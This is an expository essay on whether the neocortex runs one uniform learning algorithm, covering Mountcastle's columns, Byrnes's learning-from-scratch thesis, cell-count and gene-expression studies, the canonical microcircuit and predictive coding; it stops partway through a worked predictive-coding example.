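# Whether the neocortex runs a uniform learning algorithm or relies on innate structure

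## What is being disputed, and the terms it needs

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it handles sight, hearing, touch, the planning of movement, and language. It makes up about nine tenths of the cerebral cortex; the remaining tenth, which includes the hippocampus, has fewer layers. According to *Primary Somatosensory and Motor Cortex*, an introductory text hosted by the University of Alberta, the whole cerebral cortex is 2 to 4 millimetres thick and would cover roughly 2,600 square centimetres if flattened, about the area of a square half a metre on a side.

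Anatomists usually divide the sheet's depth into six layers, numbered from the surface inward. Layer 4, which is dense with small granule cells, receives fibres from the thalamus, a structure below the cortex that relays most sensory signals to it. Anatomists also divide the sheet's surface into areas, such as V1 (the primary visual cortex), each with its own connections, mix of cells and function. Motor cortex is an exception to the six-layer pattern because it lacks a granular layer 4, and its layer 3 is thinner (Shipp, 2005, *The importance of being agranular*). The subcortical structures beneath the sheet include the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which can control much of an animal's behaviour without the cortex.

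Areas of the neocortex look far more alike under a microscope than their functions would suggest, and researchers have disagreed for close to a century about how to interpret this similarity. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* describes the two poles of the debate. The "modularist" pole descends from the maps of Korbinian Brodmann and Constantin von Economo, who drew sharp borders between areas. On this view, each area has its own circuitry that transforms its input in a particular way. At the "connectionist" pole, areas are networks of similar units that come to differ mainly through learning.

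### Mountcastle's proposal

The idea that one operation runs everywhere in the neocortex goes back to Vernon Mountcastle (1918–2015), a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In the 1950s he recorded from the touch areas of anaesthetised cats. When he pushed an electrode straight down, every neuron along its path responded to the same spot on the body and the same kind of stimulus. When he pushed it in at a slant, he found a run of neurons with shared properties, then abruptly a run with different ones. He concluded that the cortex consists of vertical columns of cooperating cells. Nobody could see such columns in stained tissue, and *Vernon B. Mountcastle* (Merzenich, 2019) recounts that two of Mountcastle's collaborators asked him to leave their names off the manuscript.

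In 1978 Mountcastle extended the idea of the column from the touch areas to the whole neocortex. In the central passage, reproduced in Information Philosopher's online profile *Vernon Mountcastle*, he wrote that processing by local modules is "qualitatively similar" in all regions, and that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". In his view, a region is visual because it receives input from the eyes, and motor because of where its output goes. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, describes two findings that supported this view. Rockel and colleagues had counted about 110 neurons in a small cylinder of tissue in every cortical area they examined, and Rakic had shown that young neurons in the embryo migrate outward along radial guide cells, which would produce the same vertical bands everywhere.

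Mountcastle's claim was narrower than some later versions of it. He explicitly distinguished it from Karl Lashley's "equipotentiality", the older idea that one part of the cortex can stand in for another. He also did not write of an algorithm. That word comes from Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur turned brain theorist, whose book *On Intelligence* (2004) credits Mountcastle with "a common algorithm" performed by all regions. (The forum essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes the passage at length.) Information Philosopher objects that claiming similar processing is weaker than claiming a shared algorithm. The objection is fair, because two areas could both sharpen contrasts and pool inputs without one step-by-step procedure describing both. Hawkins allows for variation between areas and claims only that they have a great deal in common.

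The column has held up less well than the proposal built on it. Responses in the touch areas change abruptly about every 500 micrometres, but stained sections show no boundary at those points, and Mountcastle's later move to a smaller "minicolumn" did not help much. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) presents wiring data in which 90% of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn. A shared operation does not strictly need a sharply bounded unit, but without one it is harder to say exactly what repeats across the cortex.

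Nobody has established what the common operation is. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017), which favours the proposal that there is one, gives this as one reason the proposal remains controversial. Another reason it gives is that people find it hard to imagine a single function that would serve every kind of sensing and thinking. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* concludes, with qualifications, that regular structure implies a single algorithm. It holds that similar principles seem to fit the primary sensory areas, but that other principles may be at work elsewhere. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, think it more likely that similar-looking tissue performs many different computations.

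### Five claims that people run together

Much of the argument goes wrong because "the cortex is uniform" can mean at least five things.

- Uniform tissue: the same layers and cell types occur everywhere, in roughly the same numbers.
- Uniform circuit: those cells connect to one another in the same pattern everywhere. Researchers call the proposed pattern the canonical microcircuit.
- Uniform learning rule: the same procedure governs how activity strengthens or weakens connections in every area.
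- Learning from scratch: an area's output is useless to the animal until the area has learned something.
- General-purpose ability: cortex can learn to do a very wide range of tasks well, including ones that evolution never prepared it for.

None of these guarantees the next. Identical cells in identical layers can be wired differently at a scale that ordinary stains do not reveal, and identical circuits can contain synapses that change under different conditions. A shared synaptic mechanism does not settle whether an area learns from scratch, since the same mechanism might store a large body of learned knowledge in one place and a single adjustable number in another. Learning from scratch does not guarantee general ability. A blank flash drive learns from scratch in the sense above, because it starts out useless and fills up with useful content, but it has no general ability.

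The flash drive example comes from Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, part of a series on AI safety. Byrnes believes that the cortex runs more or less one algorithm, but his claim that it learns from scratch doesn't depend on this. He writes that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 different parts and still learn from scratch. How many algorithms there are and whether their useful output has to be learned are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

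| | Learned: useless until experience tunes it | Built in: useful before any learning |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | Hawkins's reading of Mountcastle: the same procedure in every area, which becomes visual or motor through its connections | "Evolutionary pretraining": one learning algorithm whose starting connections evolution has already tuned |
| Many algorithms | Byrnes's hypothetical cortex with 50,000 learning algorithms | "Evolved modularity": separate specialised modules, each with its own inherited design |

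Byrnes puts evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker in the "evolved modularity" camp. He also argues that anyone who accepts a uniform cortex should accept learning from scratch, because areas of the adult cortex do very different things and he sees no way for one algorithm to produce those differences except by learning from different inputs. This argument is persuasive if the cortex starts out uniform down to the strength of its connections. It is less so if there is pretraining, meaning that every area runs the same algorithm but evolution has given each one different starting strengths. Whether the genome has room to store those strengths is a separate question.

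Tissue that adapts to whatever input it receives is not necessarily a general learner, either. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares cortex to stem cells, which start out alike and specialise according to their surroundings. Each patch of cortex might inherit the same set of programs and switch on the one for vision when it receives visual signals. Such a cortex would look uniform at first and take on new roles when rewired, but it would still belong in the bottom right of the table. The essay's author once thought this the most likely account, but moved away from it after seeing a single deep learning method do well at image recognition, speech synthesis and the board game Go.

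### What a learner can have before it learns

Byrnes defines the cortex as learning from scratch if its first outputs improve the animal's fitness no more often than chance would, and get better only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He hypothesizes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which together make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, all learn this way. He excludes the brainstem and hypothalamus.

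A uniform learning algorithm is not a blank slate, because a learner can have a lot of structure in place before it learns anything. A convolutional network, a standard kind of program for recognising images, is an example. Suppose the network receives a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels. A unit in its first layer takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies each of the nine brightness values by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. The network repeats this with the same nine weights at every position in the picture. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and the last layer gives a probability to each possible label, such as "cat".

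The initial weights are random, so at first the labels are no better than guesses. Training needs a loss function, a measure of how wrong the network is. A common choice is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label: L is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. The learning rule then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

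new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes as the weight w changes. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, which means that the designer chooses it and the learning rule does not change it. The architecture is how many units there are and which connect to which.

That plan contains a lot of knowledge about pictures. If each of 10,000 units had its own connection to each of the 10,000 pixels, the first layer would have 100 million weights to learn, whereas one sliding 3 by 3 filter has nine. The reduction comes from assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make it favour some hypotheses before it has seen any data. This network has a strong inductive bias even though its initial weights are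 random.

In a brain, the learning rule would govern changes at synapses, and the architecture would be the large-scale wiring between areas and to the thalamus. Hyperparameters could include learning rates that differ from area to area, or that fall when a sensitive period closes. The brain also needs an equivalent of the loss function, and Byrnes expects supervisory signals from outside the cortex to be part of it. All of this can be inherited, and he concedes it may be complicated, citing the 180 distinguishable areas that Glasser and colleagues mapped in 2016. He denies only that the genome sets the synapses to useful values in advance.

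A reader commenting on Byrnes's post used his example to argue that learners evidently need a head start. People invented convolutional networks, the reader pointed out, because fully connected networks with random weights were poor at classifying images. Byrnes replied that switching from one design to the other only exchanges one learning-from-scratch algorithm for another. Both are right, because the head start is real and lies in the architecture. The reader still doubted whether real brains confine their head start to the architecture in this way, and only experiments can settle that.

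Byrnes's position on uniformity is also somewhat loose, because he counts differences in layer thickness, and even the missing layer 4 of motor cortex, as different hyperparameters of one algorithm. If enough such differences are allowed, almost any two areas could pass as variants of each other. His own standard is more useful: a researcher who understood in detail how one area works should be well on the way to understanding any other.

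Even if the cortex learns from scratch, nurture need not outweigh nature, because an animal can be born with plenty of useful behaviour without any contribution from its cortex. The brainstem has its own circuits for vision and movement, and in mice a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

Finally, Byrnes warns against confusing learning from scratch with plasticity, which covers any lasting change in the brain under specific conditions. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. This is plasticity, but the circuit is something like a counter, because evolution designed all of it and left one quantity open. A learning-from-scratch system may adjust millions of quantities and would probably work better if it were larger, while it's unclear what enlarging a counter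 of fights would even mean.

Byrnes is interested in this question because of brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks by principles similar to the brain's. If the cortex learns from scratch, engineers would need to copy its learning algorithm but not the contents of an adult brain. The resulting machine would hold its concepts in a vast unlabelled store, so a programmer who wanted it to aim at curing Alzheimer's disease would have no easy way to locate that concept.

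### Three meanings of "innate"

People call a trait innate when it is present at birth, when the animal did not learn it, or when the genes specify it. The word seems clear because all three are often true of the same trait, but a trait can also meet some of these criteria without meeting all of them.

A trait can be present at birth and still be learned, because a fetus already has sounds, its own limb movements and signals from its organs to learn from. By three months, when psychologists already test infants, a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds of experience. A trait can also appear after birth without being learned, as adult teeth do.

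Learned behaviour can also owe its form to the genes. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can detect a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird tries out sounds, keeps those that register as good, and ends up with the song of its species. Most people would call that song innate, even though the bird had to learn to sing it, without a teacher.

Wiring that isn't learned need not be specified by the genes. Fruit flies with identical genomes differ in how inputs connect to their Kenyon cells, which are neurons in a brain region involved in learning. Chance during development may account for some of this variation.

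The same commenter raised a harder question about when learning is supposed to start. It could be when the first synapses form, when the brain has finished pruning its surplus synapses, at birth, or when the senses begin to send signals. In the commenter's view, the brain sets up its connections and refines them at the same time, so where to draw the line between the two is subjective. Byrnes answered with a different kind of test, asking whether a program that did what the neocortex does, and for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. That is a reasonable way to state the hypothesis, but it is not much help to someone running experiments on newborn animals.

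Retinal waves are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes can see, and they help to shape the visual cortex. They come from inside the animal, so if innate structure means organisation that develops without learning from the outside world, any order they produce is innate. But Byrnes suggests that the waves may act as practice data for the cortex's ordinary learning algorithm, and in that case the cortex has also learned this order from scratch. An orderly visual cortex in an animal that has never seen anything would therefore show that the order does not depend on sight, but not whether the cortex had to learn it.

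## Comparing cells and gene expression across cortical areas

The claim that cortical tissue is uniform is the easiest of the five to test, because testing it only requires counting cells and sorting them into types. But anatomists have disagreed about the counts for more than forty years.

### Neurons under a patch of surface

Earlier work on monkeys had found, surprisingly, that a strip of motor cortex held as many neurons as a strip from a touch area, although the two areas differ markedly in thickness. In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) extended the count to six areas (motor, touch, frontal, temporal, parietal and visual) in the mouse, rat, cat, macaque and human. They cut the brains at right angles to the surface into slices 25 micrometres thick, stained the slices, and counted every neuron in a strip 30 micrometres wide, from the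 surface down to the white matter, the mass of nerve fibres beneath the cortex.

Outside the visual cortex, the averages were similar, at 109 to 115 neurons per strip in the macaque and 102 to 108 in humans. V1 had a similar count to other areas in the mouse, rat and cat, but about 268 neurons per strip in the macaque and 259 in humans. Each strip covered 30 by 25 micrometres of surface. Human tissue shrank by 18% in each direction during preparation, so a strip came from about 1,100 square micrometres of fresh cortex. This gives roughly 100,000 neurons under each square millimetre, and about two and a half times as many in primate V1.

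Some checks on these numbers are reassuring. Two people counted independently, and when one macaque's V1 gave 170 neurons instead of 270, the slices turned out to be 15 micrometres thick, which accounts for the difference. Rockel and colleagues also say that their figures agree well with those in Brody's older study of ageing, but Brody found almost twice as many neurons in the superior temporal gyrus as in three other areas. Rockel's team took their human temporal samples from that same gyrus and found nothing unusual.

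*Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (Carlo and Stevens, 2013) repeated the study with stereology, which estimates totals by counting cells in systematically placed samples of thicker sections, under rules meant to prevent double counting. It confirmed the original result and also found that the number of glial cells (non-neuronal support cells) depends on the thickness of the cortex but not on the area or species. A later stereological count again put primate V1 at 2.5 times the usual figure. It also found 1.7 times the usual figure in V2, the visual area next to V1, where the 1980 study had counted the standard 110, so V1 is not the only exception in primates.

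### Why other counts disagree

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators count neurons with a different method, the isotropic fractionator. They grind preserved tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, stain the nuclei to distinguish neurons from other cells, and estimate the total from counts of small samples. Dividing the total by the surface area of the cortex gives an average density. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 10,752 neurons per square millimetre in an African elephant, 80,064 in a human and 122,998 in a squirrel monkey.

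The density is clearly not constant across mammals, although both figures come from small samples. The elephant figure comes from one animal. The human figure comes from *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, 2013), which used one hemisphere from one 65-year-old woman. Small samples can't explain a sevenfold gap, and Haug had earlier found about 15,000 per square millimetre in the elephant. Grinding can damage nuclei and lower the count, but to explain the gap it would have to destroy about six of every seven elephant nuclei while sparing the human ones.

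Comparing areas of the same brain is more relevant to the uniformity debate than comparing species, because an elephant's cortex could be sparse everywhere and still be uniform. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, dissected the cortex of four mice into 18 areas and found a 4.5-fold range in neurons per square millimetre. A few of these areas, such as the piriform cortex, which handles smell, are outside the neocortex proper, but the highest and lowest values both come from areas within it. The table compares their results with the 1980 mouse counts for the closest matching areas.

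| Mouse area | Neurons per strip (Rockel and colleagues) | Neurons per square millimetre (Herculano-Houzel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 111 | 42,013 |
| Parietal | 105 | 59,653 |
| Motor | 109 | 66,598 |
| Temporal (second study: mainly auditory) | 111 | 79,178 |
| V1 | 112 | 90,650 |
| Touch | 112 | 83,689 (face); 111,319 (limbs and trunk) |

The values in the first column are nearly constant, while those in the second vary by a factor of more than two and a half. Sampling is part of the explanation. Rockel and colleagues counted only 20 strips per area in the mouse, with a combined width of 0.6 millimetres, so they could have missed variation within an area. The fractionator uses all the tissue in an area, but in the mouse study that used it, between a quarter and a third of the cells were lost during slicing and dissection. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up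 every area's count by the same factor, so if some areas lost more cells than others, they would look sparser than they are. The surface areas came from a published atlas rather than from the dissected mice, so a misplaced cut would also distort the ratio.

*Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between methods of counting cells. Stereology depends on whether the samples represent a large and varied structure. The fractionator avoids that problem, but it relies entirely on the stain to tell cells apart and destroys all information about where each cell was. Fixing and staining can bias any of these methods.

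Evidence from primates suggests that the variation is real, though its exact size is uncertain. *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* describes a survey of the whole cortex in four primate species, which found that densities varied in a similar pattern in each species and were highest in V1. The constant number seems to be a fair approximation for the places that Rockel and colleagues sampled, but it doesn't hold throughout the cortex.

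The studies that found unequal densities also found that volume and neuron number are related in the same way across most of the cortex. In the mouse, an area's volume rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and only the three visual areas clearly depart from this pattern, with more neurons in the same space. In the human hemisphere that Ribeiro and colleagues studied, one relationship between volume and neuron number held everywhere except in the occipital cortex, at the back. It held even in the prefrontal cortex, which people often credit with special human abilities.

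We can infer little about learning algorithms from either result. An artificial network with 200 units in a layer can learn by the same rule as one with 100, and two networks of equal size can learn by different rules. A total neuron count also combines neurons that excite their targets with those that inhibit them, and neurons that connect locally with those that reach the spinal cord.

### Cell types in different proportions

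Researchers can sort the cells by gene expression. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes but use different ones, and a cell copies each gene it is using into RNA. The RNA in a nucleus can therefore be used to identify the cell's type. Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, measured the RNA in more than 1.1 million nuclei, taken after death from five donors. They sampled eight areas: the primary motor, touch, auditory and visual areas, and four association areas, which combine information from several sources.

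All 24 subclasses, the study's broad classes of cell, appeared in all eight areas. Even the motor cortex, which has no visible layer 4, contained the excitatory neurons typical of that layer, though fewer of them. This weakens one of the oldest arguments against uniformity, that some areas lack a layer that others have.

The agreement on 24 subclasses, however, is partly a product of the method. The team assigned each nucleus to a subclass by its similarity to an earlier reference list from motor cortex, so a subclass missing from motor cortex would have had no label of its own. The shared subclasses still reflect some common gene expression, because between 20% and 70% of the genes that distinguish a given subclass did so in every area.

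The proportions of cell types differed greatly between areas. Layer 4 neurons made up 3% to 30% of an area's excitatory neurons, while a type of layer 5 neuron that sends its output beyond the cerebrum ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Many of these proportions changed gradually from the front of the brain to the back, and neighbouring areas tended to be the most alike. Comparing only two distant areas could easily make a gradual change look like a sharp difference.

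V1 stood apart from this gradient. Its ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons was more than double that of the other areas. When the team sorted cells more finely, into 120 to 142 types per area, several excitatory types and some inhibitory ones occurred only in V1. Its mix of interneurons, the mostly local inhibitory cells, included many more of the kind that makes the protein parvalbumin and fewer of several others. A second technique, which labels cells in intact slices, confirmed the differences in proportions between V1 and a temporal area, so the way the team extracted the nuclei did not cause them.

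Earlier studies mostly missed this variety. *Cortical Cartography* reports that most surveys of adult human cortex found no striking differences between areas when they measured RNA from all the cells in a tissue sample together. This method averages across cells, so even a fifty-fold change in a rare cell type is barely detectable.

In *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality*, Palmer, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to nine areas and about 1.7 million usable nuclei, and again sorted the cells into 24 subclasses. Cells of the same subclass expressed different genes in different areas. Neurons in sensory areas built several families of receptors from different subunits than neurons in association areas did, and the expression of genes that handle calcium changed from the front of the cortex to the back. Receptors determine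 how a neuron responds to chemical signals, and calcium inside the cell helps to trigger changes in synaptic strength, so both differences could affect how an area learns.

The number of genes found to differ between cortical areas depends heavily on the statistical method. Palmer and colleagues found 4,101 differences with one standard method and 21,234 with another, and the longer list included only about 70% of the shorter one. Gene expression data also don't show what effect a difference has. For example, swapping one receptor subunit for another might only make synapses change more slowly, which would be a local setting of a common learning rule. Or it might alter the conditions under which synapses change at all, which would be closer to a different rule.

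### What happens when the eyes are removed

An adult area's mix of cells could be inherited, or it could result from the signals the area receives. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024) tested this in mice in *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*. They measured the activity of 104 marker genes in about 4.2 million cortical neurons from nine hemispheres, working directly in brain slices to preserve each cell's position. Areas largely shared the same fine-grained types of neuron but in different proportions, and these proportions alone were enough to predict which area a piece of cortex came from. Areas with similar proportions also tended to be strongly connected to one another, and the team called these groups of areas modules.

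They then removed both eyes from newborn mice and later compared them with littermates that had kept their eyes. In the mice without eyes, the mixture in the visual areas shifted towards that of neighbouring areas in the same module. Signals from the eyes therefore help to make a visual area distinct from its neighbours. But the shift stayed within the module, which suggests that something other than the eyes determines the broader organisation into modules.

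Removing a newborn mouse's eyes takes away more than sight, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing itself shapes the cells of V1. The retinas produce retinal waves even before the eyes open, and removing the eyes stops these waves. It also removes the retina's nerve fibres and any chemical support they give to their targets.

Keeping animals in the dark is a cleaner test of vision's effects because it leaves the eyes in place. Cheng, Butrus and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-dependent specification of cell types and function in the developing cortex*, combined visual deprivation with measurements of gene expression in mouse V1. The excitatory types in the upper layers needed vision to develop normally, while the deeper excitatory types and the inhibitory types were already present before the eyes opened. Some of the cellular identity recorded in an adult atlas of V1 therefore reflects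 visual experience.

### Dendrites, and the limits of a parts list

Neurons of the same broad type can also differ in shape. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, receive much of their input on small spines along their branches, or dendrites. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* describes measurements by Elston and Rosa of layer 3 pyramidal cells in macaques and marmosets. In V1, the lower dendrites of these cells spread over a small area, branch relatively little and carry few spines. All three measures are higher in V2 and higher still in visual areas further forward, so neurons there can receive many more inputs than those in V1.

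The pattern fits the differences in neuron density. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, which covers 742 sites, suggests that densely packed regions have small neurons that preserve information by responding to few inputs, while sparser regions have larger neurons that combine more information. This proposal about function is inferred from anatomy, and cell counts cannot confirm it.

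Both camps can explain almost all of these results. The fifty-fold range in one type of layer 5 neuron, for example, is compatible with a single algorithm. These neurons carry signals out of the cerebrum, so an area with more to send would need more of them whatever algorithm it ran. Their number can be treated as a setting, like the number of output units in an artificial network. So can the number of inputs to each neuron, which an engineer would count as part of the architecture. Someone who believes in specialised areas can reply that evolution adjusted these quantities because each area does a different job.

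The cell types that occur only in V1 are harder to describe as settings of a shared circuit, since they look like additional parts. They don't settle the question until we know whether they have a new function or the same one as related cells elsewhere. An atlas of cell types can't be used to determine this, because it doesn't record the connections that would make up a canonical microcircuit. Anatomists have studied the primary sensory and motor areas much more than the rest of the cortex, and in primates V1 is unusual in its density, its balance of excitation and inhibition, its interneurons and its dendrites. A circuit worked out in primate V1 may therefore not represent other areas well.

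## Comparing circuits, and the search for one shared algorithm

### The canonical microcircuit

The best-known proposal for a circuit that repeats across the neocortex comes from Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin, who studied the primary visual cortex of cats. They recorded from inside single neurons while stimulating the fibres that arrive from the thalamus, and they stained neurons with an enzyme to trace their branches. *Expanding connectomics to the laminar level* sets out the basic route that a signal takes:

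1. Fibres from the thalamus excite neurons in layer 4.
2. Layer 4 neurons excite neurons in layers 2 and 3.
3. Layers 2 and 3 drive layers 5 and 6.
4. Layers 5 and 6 send signals back to the thalamus, and layer 5 also reaches other structures below the cortex.

A single pulse to the thalamic fibres produced a short excitation and then a much longer inhibition. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* explains that this happens because the fibres excite both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. In the pyramidal cells of the upper layers, excitation was more prominent and inhibition took longer to peak than in those of the deep layers. Douglas and Martin inferred that inhibition is stronger in the deep layers.

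Only about 4% of the synapses in V1's input layer come from the thalamus, according to *A DCM study of spectral asymmetries in feedforward and feedback connections*, and most of the rest come from nearby cortical neurons. Recurrent connections, which lead from a group of cells back to the same group, can amplify the weak thalamic signal. If a group returns 80% of its activity to itself, one unit of input produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 units of activity. Activity would grow without limit if the returned fraction reached 100%, but inhibition lowers that fraction.

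Pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 are well placed to do the amplifying. *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* cites an estimate that connections among them make up 20% of all excitatory synapses in cat V1. When Girardin and Martin silenced clusters of neurons there with an inhibitory chemical, some of the cells that those clusters connect to fired less, as expected if the clusters had been amplifying their activity. Others fired more, presumably because the silenced cells had been driving inhibitory neurons. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* summarises earlier work suggesting that this arrangement lets V1 amplify weak signals, which makes them easier to detect, and suppress strong ones, which makes them easier to tell apart.

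### Does the same circuit occur everywhere?

The microcircuit is partly a replacement for Mountcastle's column, which has problems besides its lack of borders. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* points out that many areas do not respond in a columnar way. In primary auditory cortex, for example, maps of sound features often occupy some layers and not others. Columns also vary between species, and even between individuals, with no obvious effect on what the animal can do. Rats and squirrels have neurons tuned to the orientation of edges but no orientation columns. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lack ocular dominance columns, the alternating bands of cells in V1 that prefer one eye or the other. If animals see equally well with and without columns, columns are unlikely to be the unit of computation.

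The microcircuit avoids some of this trouble because it specifies which types of cell connect, without setting a boundary around them or requiring neighbouring cells to respond alike. Researchers don't yet know whether it holds for all mammals. Some critics of the column also reject the microcircuit. Horton and Adams think anatomists will have to describe each area's circuits separately, and that looking for a common building block is a mistake.

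Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, object to using V1 as the model because it is perhaps the most extreme area in the cortex. Most other areas have fewer cells and less distinct layers. At the opposite extreme, some areas have little or no layer 4, which leaves no obvious place for the first step of the standard route. Beul and Hilgetag think it unlikely that connections stay the same while the structure around them varies so much.

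Researchers know little about the circuits of those areas. *Agranular frontal cortical microcircuit underlying cognitive control in macaques* (2024) offers what it calls a first draft of the circuit in frontal cortex without a layer 4. Most of the available data on macaque frontal cortex came from areas that do have a layer 4, and mainly from their upper layers. To fill the gap, the model assumes that connections within the deep layers follow the same pattern as those within the upper layers. Because it assumes some uniformity, it can't be used as evidence that circuits are uniform.

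The measured differences that Marcus and colleagues collected are more informative. In motor cortex, the strongest local route runs downward from layer 2 to layer 5, whereas primary sensory areas have prominent upward routes from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 and from layer 5 to layer 2. Neurons in frontal cortex are much more likely to connect back to one another than neurons in primary sensory cortex. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when activated repeatedly, but some in frontal cortex strengthen briefly instead, which may help sustain activity after a stimulus ends. These findings come from separate studies, so differences in method could explain some of the contrast, but the wiring does not appear to be the same throughout the cortex.

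There is also some evidence of regularity. In his talk *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, Marcus (2014) cited a study of rodent touch cortex by Sean Hill, Henry Markram and colleagues in which the types of cell present accounted for about 75% of the variation in how the cells connected. If that held across the cortex, similar cells would imply similar circuits. But the study covered only one area, and a comparison of species suggests that cell counts alone can be misleading. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (2022) used electron microscopy to map synapses in samples from mice, macaques and humans. The human samples had 2.5 times as many inhibitory interneurons as the mouse samples, but human pyramidal cells did not receive a correspondingly larger share of inhibitory input, because the interneurons connected more to one another. Mapping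 several areas of one brain in the same way would test the canonical microcircuit far better than anything described so far.

### One pattern of electrical activity in fourteen areas

Recording electrical activity is a quicker way to compare many areas with a single method. In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024) inserted probes with up to 32 contacts through the depth of the cortex in 14 areas of macaque monkeys, from V1 to the prefrontal cortex. Each contact measured the local field potential, the combined electrical signal of many nearby neurons. Fast rhythms (gamma, 50 to 150 cycles per second) were strongest in the upper layers, and slower ones (alpha-beta, 10 to 30) were strongest in the deep layers. The two trends crossed at about layer 4, which the team checked by burning tiny marks into the tissue at 24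 probe sites and finding them under the microscope.

The pattern appeared even in a premotor area with a poorly developed layer 4, but not in every recording. The researchers identified it by eye in 61% of 810 recordings. An algorithm with fixed frequency bands found it in 64%, and one that searched for the best bands found it in 81%. Recordings from the same area resembled each other more than recordings from different areas did. In mice the pattern was much more diffuse.

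Mackey, Duecker and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, tested the claim on new recordings from V1 and two auditory regions. They could measure the pattern in 61% to 64% of the recordings and called it common but by no means universal. The crossing point identified layer 4 in only about a third of recordings. The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain-wave claim* gives the figures in their published commentary as 40% and 32% for the auditory regions and only 8% for V1.

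Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues (2025) replied in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies*. They analysed the critics' own recordings and found the pattern in 66% of them, or 78% with a revised algorithm. They also objected that Mackey and colleagues had located layer 4 indirectly, from the first electrical response to a stimulus, whereas the original study had used marks in the tissue.

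The two groups therefore nearly agree on how often the pattern appears when a person looks for it, but disagree on whether two thirds is enough to call it ubiquitous. The location of layer 4 is harder to settle. Marks in tissue are better evidence than an electrical proxy, but only three of the original marked sites were in V1. The original team had also reported that the slow rhythms in V1 peaked in the wrong place, below the cortex. Aitor Morales-Gregorio, an outside neuroscientist, told The Transmitter that the pattern may exist but that the 2024 conclusions were far too optimistic about how general it is.

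Even a universal pattern would tell us little about what each area computes. The pattern was almost identical whether or not the monkey was looking at a stimulus, which suggests it reflects the permanent arrangement of the layers more than any particular task. An early response in layer 4 after a stimulus is a more direct sign of the canonical route, but Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues found it in only 51% of recordings, and less often in higher areas than in visual ones. That could mean the route differs in higher areas, or just that a picture on a screen drives them less strongly.

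### Predictive coding, worked through

The microcircuit describes how a signal travels, but a learning algorithm also has to specify how connections change. The most popular candidate is predictive coding. In Rao and Ballard's classic 1999 version, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level sends up only the error in that prediction. *A DCM study of spectral asymmetries in feedforward and feedback connections* argues that the canonical microcircuit contains the connections this scheme needs.

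The smallest useful example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one unit above them with activity r. Let the inputs be the brightness of two neighbouring points in an image, measured from the average, so that 1 is bright and −1 is dark. The unit predicts each input by multiplying its own activity by a weight, and the error is whatever remains:

eᵢ = xᵢ − wᵢr

The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, L = ½(e₁² + e₂²). Two things happen when an input arrives. The unit's activity changes first, quickly, until no further change would reduce the loss, which is the point at which w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ = 0. Then the weights change slowly. The derivative of L with respect to wᵢ is −eᵢr, so a step downhill is:

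new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η eᵢr

Each weight changes in proportion to the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other. Both quantities are available at the synapse, which is a large part of why the rule appeals to biologists.

Two hypothetical patches of cortex have the same learning rule, starting weights of (1, 0) and learning rate of 0.5. Patch A receives points that are bright together, while patch B receives a bright point next to a dark one.

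| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Input (x₁, x₂) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Activity r after settling | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
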